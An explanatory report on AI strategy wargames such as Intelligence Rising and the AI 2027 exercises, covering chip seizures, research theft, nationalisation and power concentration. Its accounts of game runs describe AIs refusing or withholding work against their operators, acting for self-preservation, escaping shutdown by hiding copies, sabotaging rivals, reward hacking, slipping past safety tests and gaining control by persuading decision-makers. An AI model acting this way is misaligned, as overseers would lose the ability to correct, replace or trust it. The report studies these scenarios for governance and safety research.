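In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute. The Chinese military invaded and seized the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. American and other Western companies then had to depend on the few factories elsewhere, and in some games China restarted production and used the chips itself.

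Seizing Taiwan's chip factories gives China more control only if it can get them running again. Otherwise everyone, including China, is short of chips. This may be why the facilitators don't consider Taiwan a "game changer", though they call it important and say that an invasion set Western companies back significantly. Interruptions to the chip supply usually slowed AI progress without stopping it. They also raised tensions, as the American chip ban did in the Paris game that TIME described.

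### Stealing the leader's work

A team that couldn't hire enough researchers could steal what other people's researchers had made. The facilitators report that such theft was one of the most common things they saw across all their games. Thieves usually wanted algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to develop it.

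Governments did more of the spying, though companies spied too. In a typical case, the Chinese government secretly broke into Alphabet's systems, watched its research and copied the results. Players also used older methods, such as bribing Chinese employees of Western AI companies to pass on secrets.

Theft normally adds a contender, but it can put one side in control if the thief already has the stronger military or cyber forces and lacks only the research. Sabotage concentrates control more directly, since it sets a rival back without giving anyone else a copy of its research. Teams used cyber power for both. Because governments stole more often than companies did, theft probably also moved some advanced AI from companies to states.

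Players who had done well for the whole game were frequently blindsided near the end, when they realised that their success might count for nothing because they had not secured their systems. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors compare the theft of AI research to Nazi Germany taking control of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two centres of the American atomic bomb project, in 1944. Germany had no way of getting an army there, but stealing AI research doesn't require one.

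### Secret research behind public promises

Secret research allowed a team to get ahead before its rivals could react. In most games, most teams used underhand tactics in private while condemning other teams' unethical behaviour in public. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did.

Secrecy has drawbacks, which may be why companies did not hide everything. In the interview *Shahar Avin on How to Strategically Regulate Advanced AI*, the facilitator says that a real company with a new result can either publish it or keep it secret. Publishing improves the company's reputation, attracts talented people and lets it benefit from what others build on the result. Secrecy lets it continue the research alone. A company in the game faces much the same choice. Secrecy probably makes most sense in the last turn or two, when new recruits would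 arrive too late to help.

Secrecy helped China's player in the online game that ended with China ruling the world. The player put large resources into secret moves from the first turn while publicly working for international agreement on safe AI. The American side drafted a clause requiring China to promise not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. China's player then posted a revised draft without the clause, and the American player, who was in a hurry, signed it without noticing the change.

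Alphabet's player, by contrast, researched the last steps towards AGI openly, having wanted to do it secretly but not understood how secret actions worked. China attacked at once. The facilitator later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project hidden, although he would have wanted a dice roll to decide it. Experience may have mattered as much as strategy, since China's player had played before and admitted that this was a little unfair to the others.

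### Companies and governments form blocs

By the middle of the game, the four teams often acted as two blocs, one Chinese and one American. The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu as separate teams and never told them to cooperate, but their players spent most of their turns around the same table, planning their actions together. The American government had to work harder to get this kind of cooperation, and its players used the early turns to persuade American companies to join forces with them or at least agree on a strategy.

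Companies spent a fair amount of time telling both governments, including the rival one, how important AI and AI safety were. But internally they often gave safety low priority, as Axios noted. Near the end, some companies tried to get governments to fund the safety research so they wouldn't bear the cost alone.

Alliances could cross national borders. In the first structured version of the game, each organisation had two players, such as Alphabet's chief executive and the head of its AI lab. Avin and colleagues found that many kinds of coalition could be stable, including ones between governments and even between the heads of different AI labs. In the later games, each team played a whole organisation, which made it harder for a lab head to side with a foreign counterpart against the chief executive. The later record may therefore make national blocs look more natural than they are.

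In most games, governments competed through companies by funding them, buying their services, giving them political support or entering partnerships with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these proxy races. The companies stayed formally independent, but each one's research served a national side, so there were fewer independent decision-makers even before anyone tried to nationalise a company.

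American companies usually wanted something in return for cooperating with the government, such as favourable regulation. These deals often involved autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The government wanted them, and the companies had more of the research capacity needed to develop them. The request often started an argument within the company's team, which sometimes refused. But in quite a few games the companies agreed in exchange for government resources, and often did the work secretly.

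Such a deal strengthened both sides, giving the government new weapons and the company more money or fewer rules. It also gave them less reason to restrain each other. A government will find it harder to regulate a company it relies on for weapons, and the company will find it harder to refuse requests from a government whose money it relies on.

### Nationalisation and partnership

Towards the end of the game, governments often tried to nationalise companies or form public-private partnerships with them, in which the two sides share resources and authority. The new arrangement could become a team of its own, or the facilitator could merge two existing teams.

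The facilitators' paper gives one rough frequency, reporting that governments raced each other directly in "a large minority" of games. These races often required nationalisation because companies had the advantage in research. But we can't tell from this how many games included a full takeover. The "large minority" refers to games with races, not all of which involved a takeover attempt, and in that passage "nationalisation" includes partnerships, according to a footnote.

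China's government and company teams merged easily because they were already choosing their actions and research together, so the company was to some degree nationalised from the start. Players representing the Chinese company also tended to support the state when asked. A formal takeover could still bring a large gain, as in the paper's example where control of Baidu gives China a decisive lead in cyber power. But a takeover did not guarantee that China would reach RTAI first, because American companies had an advantage in talent.

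American governments had to pass the extra checks for Congress and the courts. They also tended to try late, when companies had become rich and influential. They were often slow to see what was coming, and some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued RTAI.

A government that waits until it is sure it needs a company may no longer be able to take it, because the government's chance of winning the legal contest falls as the company gains dice. In the invented turn against Alphabet, the government rolled five dice to the company's four and had about a 45% chance of winning. It would have had about a 65% chance against a company with two dice, but only 24% against one with seven.

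Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite the companies' influence to explain why American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The facilitators interpret the law more broadly, as letting federal agencies take control of a company's operations when national security depends on them. They think companies' soft power and wealth protected them from such a drastic step. Some players may also not have known about the law, since most of the games took place outside the United States.

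American governments therefore usually ended up with a partnership or something in between, such as a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. This contrast with China is weak evidence about the two countries, because the extra checks reflected the facilitators' own view of American politics. The Chinese teams' habit of sitting together is better evidence, at least about how players imagine China, because nobody told them to do it.

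### Who decided on deployment?

American partnerships often left deployment to the company and armed force to the government. In China, the state decided, and a nationalised company had no right to refuse. The two arrangements could look similar to a rival, since a government and a company worked together in both. But an American president who wanted to delay deployment might have to persuade an executive, while China's leader could order the delay.

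An American government could in principle also use its forces against the company, but it might not do so in time, as the online game shows. The American player had agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on autonomous cyber weapons, even though the research broke the agreement that the United States had sponsored. Alphabet then started work on AGI. By the time the American player realised what was happening, the team had already used both of its actions for the turn. The player only later thought of sending the military into Alphabet and letting the facilitator decide whether the rules allowed it.

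Soon afterwards, the government was defending Alphabet against China while the company tried to finish its AGI. The American player was uncomfortable with the decision but preferred a win for Alphabet to a win for China. So a government can control all the armed force on its side and still have to accept a company's choice, because stopping the company would let a rival win the race.

The game exaggerates one part of this problem, since a real president can do more than two things in two years. More realistically, officials may learn of a decision only after a company has begun to act on it, and they may lack the staff to run the system without the company. Before deployment, the government can at least threaten to withdraw money or protection, but afterwards the company may control an AI more powerful than anything the government could threaten it with.

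### Would nationalisation make the world safer?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider coordination the hardest part of developing RTAI safely. In their experience, nationalisation solved this problem best, especially when governments also made international agreements, and it gave players the greatest chance of winning.

This could work because a single owner can tell two racing American companies to stop for safety research and make them share what they know. Under separate owners, neither company wants to stop, because the other might get ahead. Agreements between countries also become simpler, because each government can answer for its own laboratories. If each party to a deal has an independent 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 41% with four parties and 64% with two.

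The facilitators saw nationalisation combined with international agreements in only a small number of games, and even then secret cheating could ruin the result. The players who chose this combination may also have been more cooperative to begin with, so they might have done well without nationalising anything.

The facilitators nevertheless recommend that real governments study nationalisation early so that they don't have to improvise it in a crisis. They suggest that the United States prepare the legal route now, with ample safeguards, so that the executive can use it at very short notice. They also want governments to address the companies' concerns in advance. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers the possibility of nationalising today's companies.

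A fast route to nationalisation would be as useful to a president who wanted to stay in power illegally as to one facing an emergency. A private company can refuse a president's request, and if there are several, they can also supply capable AI to Congress, the courts and opposition parties. Nationalising them could remove both checks. Safeguards would have to slow the president down enough for somebody to object, which is hard if nationalisation has to be possible at very short notice.

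Forethought's researchers think a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan a coup, or to weaken democracy more gradually through political strategy, propaganda and gaps in constitutional protections. They think the danger is especially great when one project is much more capable than its competitors, and merging a country's leading companies could easily create such a project.

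Leaving the companies independent is also risky, because a chief executive could plant secret loyalties in the AI. Nationalisation takes that opportunity from the executive but may give it to the president. Whether this is an improvement depends on who can see what the president asks the AI to do, and who can refuse. A partnership might preserve some ability to refuse, since the company and the government need each other. But they might also use their combined power against everyone else, as the secret weapons deals show.

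In the United States, the nationalised project would also pass to the next president. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements. The degree of disruption depended on how players portrayed the new president, and even American players found it hard to switch quickly from one party's leader to the other's.

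Organisers of Intelligence Rising could test whether nationalisation makes coordination easier. They could randomly assign groups to start with either nationalised or independent companies, then compare how often each version reached RTAI safely. They would also need to vary the safety rules, because when every project must pass its own safety roll, a merger improves the odds by reducing the number of rolls, even if nobody cooperates any better.

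The game is a much weaker test of whether a president would abuse the power that nationalisation brings. One team plays the whole American government, Congress appears only as a dice roll, and play usually stops soon after someone deploys RTAI. The first structured version was a slightly better test because the president and the secretary of defense were separate roles and one could defy the other. A proper test would probably need players for Congress, the courts, the military and the laboratory's staff, and several more turns after RTAI is deployed.

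## How do the AI 2027 exercises work, and how many ended with one person in control?

The exercises based on the AI 2027 forecast come closer than Intelligence Rising to testing whether a president or chief executive would abuse advanced AI, because many of their players represent individual people and each turn covers months instead of years. One podcast host has said that the exercises commonly end with a single person taking over. But nobody appears to have published a count of these endings, and the only percentages from the organisers are guesses about the real world.

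### The forecast and its two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future, on 3 April 2025. In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its own AI research and stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human. Its safety researchers then find signs that the system is working against them. After a whistleblower leaks their memo, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee must decide whether to keep using the system while China's leading project is only two months behind.

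The 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo opens with a video retelling of the story. In the video, the committee has ten members and votes six to four in both endings, so two people changing their minds would be enough to switch from one ending to the other.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI designs a successor that serves its own goals, and the US government deploys that successor throughout the military and the civil service. Once the AI has enough robots that it no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a bioweapon, so no human ends up in control.

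In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the system down and goes back to older, safer ones. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the computing power of the other American companies, so it holds about half of the world's AI compute. Its researchers then build a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at everything) that obeys the committee. In their summary of AI 2027, the authors call this outcome an "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

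Neither ending leaves one person in charge. The committee does not control everything, because China also has a superintelligence, which is misaligned but weaker. The Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. On Earth, though, the committee can override everyone else, so this ending counts as concentrated under the definition used here. Rodriguez and Cox later summed up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

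### The exercises behind the forecast

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Its writers worked one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next, and started over several times. They say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing advanced AI.

The two published endings of AI 2027 may not be the two most common results of the exercises. The race ending was written first and followed the authors' judgement of what was most likely at each step. For the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, they looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome. They also explored many other branches that they left out. One-person rule could therefore have been common in the exercises even though it appears in neither ending.

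The figure of 25 covers only the exercises that informed the forecast. The AI Futures Project has run more since, and other groups have used the format. For example, the organisers of the Warsaw game for animal advocates played the original once before adapting it. No public list shows how many games have taken place.

### A run from the AI's side of the table

Steven Adler's 2025 game had about a dozen players and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. The organisers chose players with experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each player pursued one character's goals, while the AI's abilities grew at the speed set out in the forecast.

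Adler played the AI, whose top priority, set by a dice roll, was its own survival. The AI became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful AI systems. Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would come up with. In his post on the forum LessWrong, he describes the roles and the dice roll, but not who was in control when play stopped.

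The roles vary between sessions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a typical game put ten people in a room. His examples of roles were the Chinese Communist Party, the US president, the chief executive of OpenBrain, the chief executive of a rival company, the NATO allies, the general public and the AIs. He also said the person playing the AIs could decide whether they were misaligned. In Adler's game, this was determined by rolling dice.

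That difference could greatly affect the endings. If players choose the AI's values, the number of AI takeovers partly reflects what they think would be interesting or realistic. If a dice roll determines the values, the number depends on the odds the organisers set. A human can rule through AI only in games where the AI is willing to obey, so the way its values are decided also affects how often a president or an executive can take over.

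A later version starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* advertises a session of three to four hours, in which the facilitator plays "Reality" and rolls dice when an action's result is uncertain. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, so a session has time for at most eight turns and the story can't go much beyond the end of 2029.

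### What the format changes about power

| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a turn | Two years | Usually one to three months |
| Speed of AI progress | Depends on the teams' research and dice rolls | Follows the forecast |
| The AI | A technology that passes or fails a safety roll | A character with goals and its own player |
| The American side | One team for the whole government and one for each company | Often a president and a chief executive as separate people |

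In Intelligence Rising, a team has to choose to develop RTAI and then succeed at the research. In Adler's game, the AI improved on a set schedule, so players had less reason to compete over research and more to compete over who would control the AI. The schedule also favours whoever can act fastest. If a new law takes six months to pass, an executive gets between two and six turns before it applies.

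The forecast's pace is very uncertain. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. With five years, rival companies could catch up and the courts could hear a case. An exercise that always uses the one-year version can't show how much the extra time would matter.

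Shorter turns also make small leads visible. OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its competitors would usually disappear within a single turn of Intelligence Rising, and the players might appear tied. When turns last one to three months, the leader has the best AI to itself for one to nine turns. An executive or a president can spend those turns using the AI against everyone else. This probably makes endings with concentrated power more common in the AI 2027 exercises, even if the players are no more ambitious.

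In Intelligence Rising, a team whose system passes the safety roll has a tool that does what the team wants. In the AI 2027 exercises, the AI has its own player, so it can refuse, make demands or pretend to obey. A president may therefore control the company and the data centres without controlling the AI, as in the game where the AI stopped doing capabilities research.

The effect of having a human play a superintelligence is harder to predict, because it could raise or lower the number of one-person endings. A human player will miss opportunities that a real superintelligence would find, so humans may stay in control more often than they would in reality. But the same limit makes a loyal AI less useful to a would-be dictator.

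Finally, separate roles allow people on the same side to turn on each other. At Adler's table, different players were the president and the chief of staff, so one could defy the other. Organisers can also give other branches of government their own players, though Kokotajlo's examples include no Congress, court or general. Without those players, the facilitator has to decide how much resistance a president would meet, as in Intelligence Rising. The Montréal version lists the US government as a single role but separates the AI company's leadership from its safety team, so it is probably better at showing a revolt inside a company than a coup inside the government.

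### How many games ended with one person in control?

The most direct statement about how the exercises end comes from *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an episode of The Win-Win Podcast released on the same day as the forecast. Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov interviewed Kokotajlo, and in the episode description they promise to explain why "so many of them end with one person taking over the world". The description doesn't say how many.

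Given the date, the hosts probably meant the exercises behind the forecast. But "so many" could mean five games out of 25, or 15 of them, and the description was written to attract listeners, so it isn't reliable evidence of which. "One person" could mean a chief executive, a president, China's leader, or even the participant who played a misaligned AI, in which case no human character had taken control.

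In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that in probably a majority of the games there was strong demand for a deal to limit AI development. The players representing the United States and China feared both misaligned AI and the weapons the other side would build with AI. But each also feared that the other would sign a deal and then train AI in a hidden data centre. Kokotajlo doesn't say how many games produced an agreement, or how many ended with one person in control.

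Kokotajlo expects so few people to hold power because a handful of companies might each run one to three top AI models in millions of copies, so about ten "minds" would make nearly all the important decisions. If developers learn to set an AI's values reliably, whoever chooses those values will control everything the copies do. He thinks anywhere from one to 100 people could be making that choice.

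By August 2026, he ranked concentration of power second among the problems of superintelligence, behind loss of control and ahead of a third world war. He told Lawfare that a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to "puppet" the US government. His argument is about what could happen, so we can't use it to estimate how often players managed it.

No tally of the endings is publicly known, so we can't say how many games finished with one person in control. A count from the original 25 games would help, but it would give only a rough estimate of how often this happens. If five had ended that way, the rate would be 20%, but with so few games, the true rate under those rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. The organisers also changed the roles and starting points between sessions, which makes it harder to treat them as repeats of one experiment.

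The AI Futures Project could eventually collect much better data. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer to build an online version that millions of people could play, with language models taking the other roles. Software could record who controlled what at the end of every game and run the same starting position thousands of times with different players. But online players would not have to betray a colleague face to face, and language models might play presidents quite differently than people would.

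### The team's guesses of 2% to 20%

Members of the AI Futures Project have also guessed how likely a company's chief executive is to become dictator in the real world if AI itself does not take over. Their personal guesses range from 2% to 20%, so even people who work together on these scenarios disagree widely.

The condition lowers the overall probability. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, for example, the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator would be between 1% and 10%. But the guesses leave out presidents and other heads of state, and the team considers a seizure of power more likely if small groups are included. The total chance that some person or small group seizes power should therefore be higher than these figures.

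At the guessed rates of 2% to 20%, the 25 exercises would have produced between zero and five chief-executive dictators on average if none had ended in an AI takeover, and no more than two or three if half had. These numbers hardly sound like the podcast hosts' "so many", though that phrase is too vague to rule them out.

The gap may exist because presidents took over more often than executives did, or because the hosts exaggerated. The games may also make takeovers easier than they would be in reality. In the forecast, one company starts with a clear lead, and the AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by one group becomes harder if several teams stay close together. The project also thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if aligning AI requires a government-led slowdown, because officials would then be watching what happens inside the company.

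Players also have less to lose than real executives, since trusting an AI that only pretends to be loyal would lose them only the game. The team suggests that the risk of making this mistake in real life might deter some executives from trying to take control.

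## What happened in AI 2027 runs where control of the leading AI was contested?

Players have described a handful of runs in which people, and sometimes the AIs themselves, competed for control of the most capable system. The accounts are short forum comments and blog posts, and most leave out who was in charge when play stopped. They do help show what someone gains by taking over the company, the computers or the AI's instructions, which a count of endings could not show.

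### A president takes the company and the AI stops work

In the game where the Trump administration and its allies took over the leading American AI company, the players started with an unusually well-meaning AI. A participant explains under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that the AI was "spec-aligned", meaning that it shared the aims in the company's specification for its behavior, including a flourishing future for humanity. Its main flaw was short-sighted reward hacking, or chasing a good score instead of doing the task properly.

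The AI did not trust the company's new leaders to share the specification's aims, so it refused to resume capabilities research unless the leadership changed. In the meantime, it was willing to sabotage China. With China held back, the president probably had less reason to panic and replace the AI, but also less reason to give in. No one in the discussion, including the participant, says who won.

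The participant doubts that the game was realistic, because it began with such an optimistic mix of values. That makes the AI's refusal less reassuring. The AI resisted the president because it cared more about the specification than about its new bosses. If the company had trained it to obey whoever was in charge, the takeover would have given the administration a working research programme as well as a company.

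### "Optimal China": a struggle over the AI's instructions

Thomas Kwa has played in two of these exercises. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he describes himself as a main author of a paper by METR, an AI evaluation group, on the length of tasks AI can complete. He has not revealed his role in the second game or who else was there because of the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what happened but not who was involved.

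The organisers called that second game "Optimal China". China's leaders were competent and very worried about AI, and they considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The American labs, Europe and the AI safety community behaved roughly as the players thought they would in reality. The person playing the AI drew the AI's goals from a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AIs won easily.

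At one point, a power struggle broke out inside an American lab. One of the AI's goals was to follow its specification, and the players used OpenAI's real one. The AI put principles such as human rights first and obeying its system prompt, the standing instructions written by an operator, second. It therefore mattered a great deal who wrote the prompt and who physically controlled the computers.

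The prompt mattered because one edit to it can redirect every copy of the AI that uses it, without retraining the model or winning over the staff. But the edit lasts only as long as whoever made it can keep others from accessing the machines, since a rival with access could restart the AI with a different prompt. A chief executive who legally ran the company but could not get into its systems would have little control over the AI.

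Complete control of the prompt had limits in this game. If the AI followed its specification, it would do research or make money for whoever wrote the prompt, but would not help them violate human rights. Unlike a secret loyalty, a prompt is also visible to anyone with access, and a new operator can replace it.

The person playing the AI often had copies of it with different prompts come into conflict. A reader of Kwa's account thought the game still had too few sides, and expected the real world to contain thousands or millions of AIs with equal intelligence and different goals. An organiser replied that the game did contain that many, but a few of them had nearly all the computers.

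OpenAI's data centres ran about 20% of the world's AIs at the start and a little over half at one point. Those AIs had essentially the same system prompt and worked together towards the company's goals. The five largest factions had roughly 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. If that was still true when OpenAI's share peaked, the other four averaged about 10% each. Public access to frontier AIs for part of the game did not change the outcome, though the organiser thought it might have if there had been a pause.

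Because of these shares, a dispute inside one company could matter to everyone. When one organisation runs half of the world's AIs on nearly identical instructions, whoever edits those instructions gains more power than most governments could by building their own data centres.

The shares could also change suddenly. During the game, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. For example, if Taiwan made 2% of the world's stock of compute each month and missiles destroyed four-fifths of that stock, a month's production would equal 10% of what was left. A side that controlled the factories could then recover quickly even if it had lost most of its data centres, and could soon overtake a side that had kept its own.

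### Taking power by giving advice

The AI in "Optimal China" was very eager for power but accepted some ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests did not catch it because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that those limits ruled out. Kwa does not know of good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, partly because realistic test settings are hard to construct.

He concluded from the exercises that an AI can effectively take over the world through persuasion early in the game, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Leaders cannot easily protect themselves by refusing to listen, because once AIs are capable enough, anyone who matters strategically needs AI advisers to keep up with rivals who have them. The AIs can also use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

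An AI's advice can also change the AI's own rules. A misaligned AI that follows its specification and lets people correct it is fairly safe as long as the specification is good. But if its advice gradually changes what its developers believe, they may rewrite the specification to reflect the AI's values. The AI can then pursue those values openly without breaking any rules. The president may still sign the orders and the company's managers may still approve each new version, so a list of officeholders would not show that anyone had lost control.

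AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a written story with a similar route to power. The US president shuts down Agent-4, a misaligned AI, but copies of it have already escaped. The copies contact political leaders in several dozen countries and claim that the Americans shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance. Many of these leaders already fear American power, so the claim suits them. They can also offer Agent-4 data centres and access to military technology, which it could not easily get while hiding.

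Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. No player can demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so the players or the facilitator have to decide when it has worked, and a group that expects manipulation may be too quick to decide that it has. He still thinks developers should give more priority to keeping AIs correctable, and especially to preventing them from unduly influencing their users.

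### When the United States proposed the pause

Kwa's earlier game used a scenario similar to Plan A, in which the United States leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The American leaders were much more competent, and much more worried about AI, than he expects the real ones to be. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

The difference lay partly in what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more compute and international influence, so if talks failed, it could try to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China could expect to lose, so it was happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. In "Optimal China", China was the side that wanted the pause, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned. Even Brazil, an economic partner, would not support China's proposal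 because it feared opposing Washington.

An example with invented numbers shows why the American president's beliefs about takeover risk matter so much. If the president values winning the race at 100, an AI takeover at 0 and a shared deal at 80, they will prefer the deal if they think the chance of a takeover is above 20%. A president who thinks the chance is 50% expects a value of 50 from racing and takes the deal, while one who thinks it is 5% expects 95 and refuses. If China values American dominance at 10 and has no chance of winning, it can expect at most 10 from the race, so it would accept a poor deal however small it thought the risk was.

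The two games suggest that a worried United States can get China to agree to a pause much more easily than a worried China can get the United States to agree. In "Optimal China", even putting all its resources into closing the compute gap and getting ahead on safety would have left China in a difficult position. But the games also had different American leaders, and a worried president might well have accepted a Chinese proposal, so they don't show that only America can propose a pause.

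Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and an organiser wanted to rerun the game with China pushing for a deal earlier. The game left little time for this, since nine months is only three to nine turns.

It is unclear how the humans who won the Plan A game divided power among themselves. A pause can keep AI from taking over while leaving one government far stronger than the rest. The AI Futures Project's written proposal *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan aims for companies in several countries to catch up with the leaders. If all the leading companies were in one country, he said, its government could nationalise them, leaving "one man" in control of all the AIs.

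The plan also tries to make it less dangerous for governments to destroy each other's compute. The United States and China would both have switches that could disable the new data centres if the agreement collapsed. As a cruder alternative, each country could build its centres where the other could easily seize them, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much compute would make AI research three times faster, so a race that began after years of building would be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

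The easy victory probably makes a pause look more durable than its supporters think it is. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the planners' own estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would fail in about one in eight games that covered only the first two years.

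### Unplugging every AI and still losing

David Krueger, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as the founder of Evitable, played an AI 2027 exercise in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. In the game, the AI went rogue so obviously that nobody could miss the danger. The players agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers.

It took them a few months to get everything under control. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would find a way to rebuild its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people, so they considered the game lost.

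The shutdown had taken AI away from companies and governments, but it gave no one control over any copies they had not found. Krueger says that in the real world, too, stopping a loose rogue AI would require people to find or contain every copy. This quickly gets harder as the number of copies grows. If searchers have an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, they will find all of five copies 77% of the time but all of 20 only 36% of the time.

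Still, the players judged that they would lose and did not play out the AI's recovery. An AI running on a few computers has little compute and no powerful allies. For these reasons, Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's story treats copying itself out of the company as a last resort, and first arranges for Chinese hackers to steal it. The Washington result therefore depends heavily on how easily a hidden AI could persuade people to help it or get computers another way.

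Krueger also noticed that the players had switched off all the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. One response would be to keep trustworthy AIs running so they can fight it. The researcher Paul Christiano has explored the idea that aligned AIs could compete for resources as hard as misaligned ones, so the side with more resources would tend to win. But people would have to trust those AIs with enormous power, and might have to keep making them stronger in case another rogue was hiding. Krueger prefers continued restraint. His game is the best argument for acting before any AI can escape, because the players acted on a clear warning and were still too late.

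### Misaligned AIs that would not build successors

In another exercise, all the AIs were misaligned and basically refused to improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, who calls it one of "our" tabletop exercises, says the AIs did not think they could control what they would create. The comment does not mention any attempt by humans to seize power or specify who was in control at the end.

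The AIs had much the same reason to stop as humans. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim argues that an AI working on a more powerful successor is helping to replace itself. The company will probably throw the old model away, and the new one may not share its goals. An AI that cares about its own survival or values should therefore wait until it knows how to pass those values on.

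Other commenters doubt that refusals like this would last. An AI might reason, as companies do now, that a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway. It might also find a way to improve itself without changing its values much. One commenter thinks a lead of a few months could be enough for a careful AI to stay ahead of less careful ones and eventually take over, in which case the refusal would only have given humans more time.

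### Which moves transferred control?

The games suggest that a company, its computers and its AI can each be controlled by different people. The table is inferred from these runs and the rules the players used.

| What someone gains | What it lets them do | What can still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the company | Replace its managers and direct its money | An AI that refuses to work for them |
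| The system prompt | Give new orders to every copy that uses it | Principles that the AI ranks above the prompt, or a rival with access to the computers |
| The computers | Switch the AI off or choose who can use it | Copies running elsewhere, or an attack on the data centres |
| The trust of decision-makers | Influence what they want and which rules they write | People who can check the advice independently |

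A president who nationalises a company immediately gets the kind of control in the top row but may need time to secure the next two. Until then, a few engineers with access to the machines could have more say than the president over what the AI does. An AI with no legal authority can still gain the kind of control in the bottom row. That can lead to the other kinds, because an AI that people trust as an adviser may influence who gets access to the computers and what goes into the prompt.

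A person who controlled both the prompt and the computers would come closest to full control, but only if the AI ranked obedience above everything else. The specification in "Optimal China" did not rank obedience first. Its principles gave the AI some reason to resist such a person, but they did not prevent the AI from gaining power for itself.

### When is refusal a check on a leader?

The AI that distrusted the president and the AIs that feared their successors all withheld research from the people in charge, though only the first had good values. Players who saw only the refusal could not have told whether the AI was protecting the public or itself.

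The AI's demands in return are more informative. If it refuses to help with a coup and lets a court or legislature decide what happens next, it limits the leader's power without taking it. The AI in the presidential game went further and demanded that the labs promote people it trusted. Even if its intentions were good, it was using its importance to choose who would run AI development. It was also willing to sabotage China, so it was doing more than abstaining from the struggle.

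The demand might have been justified if the administration had taken over the company illegally, though no one has reported how the takeover happened. The AI could then have offered to resume work under whoever the courts recognised as the company's lawful managers, which would have left the choice of leader to the courts rather than the AI. This would only work if the courts could find out what was going on, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that today neither Congress nor the Supreme Court knows how companies train their AIs or what the AIs are doing.

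It also matters whether people can still replace the AI. The government can replace an official who refuses an order and accepts dismissal, but if an AI prevents its developers from retraining it or using another model, every later decision requires its agreement. A commenter on Manheim's post argues that an AI determined to survive would have to permanently stop all research that could produce a dangerous successor and block every attempt to shut it down. The commenter considers this roughly equivalent to taking over the world.

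Yet an AI that people can easily replace may not be much of a check. Manheim admits that companies can punish refusals or keep trying until they get an AI that cooperates. One commenter thinks this would be harder than it sounds, because an AI might recognise its training tasks and learn to comply only on those. Another worries that methods for catching AIs that deliberately do poor work could also help an irresponsible developer force a reluctant AI to continue dangerous research.

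## What did players do in exercises built by other organisations?

Players in RAND's Day After AGI exercises only give advice, whereas a player in an AI 2027 exercise can seize a company or cut off a data centre and see the result. The RAND players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and finish by recommending a response to a crisis. Nobody plays the president or carries out the advice, so no run can end with a completed seizure of power. The exercises can still show which powers experienced officials turn to and what worries them about using those powers.

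By October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour game. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

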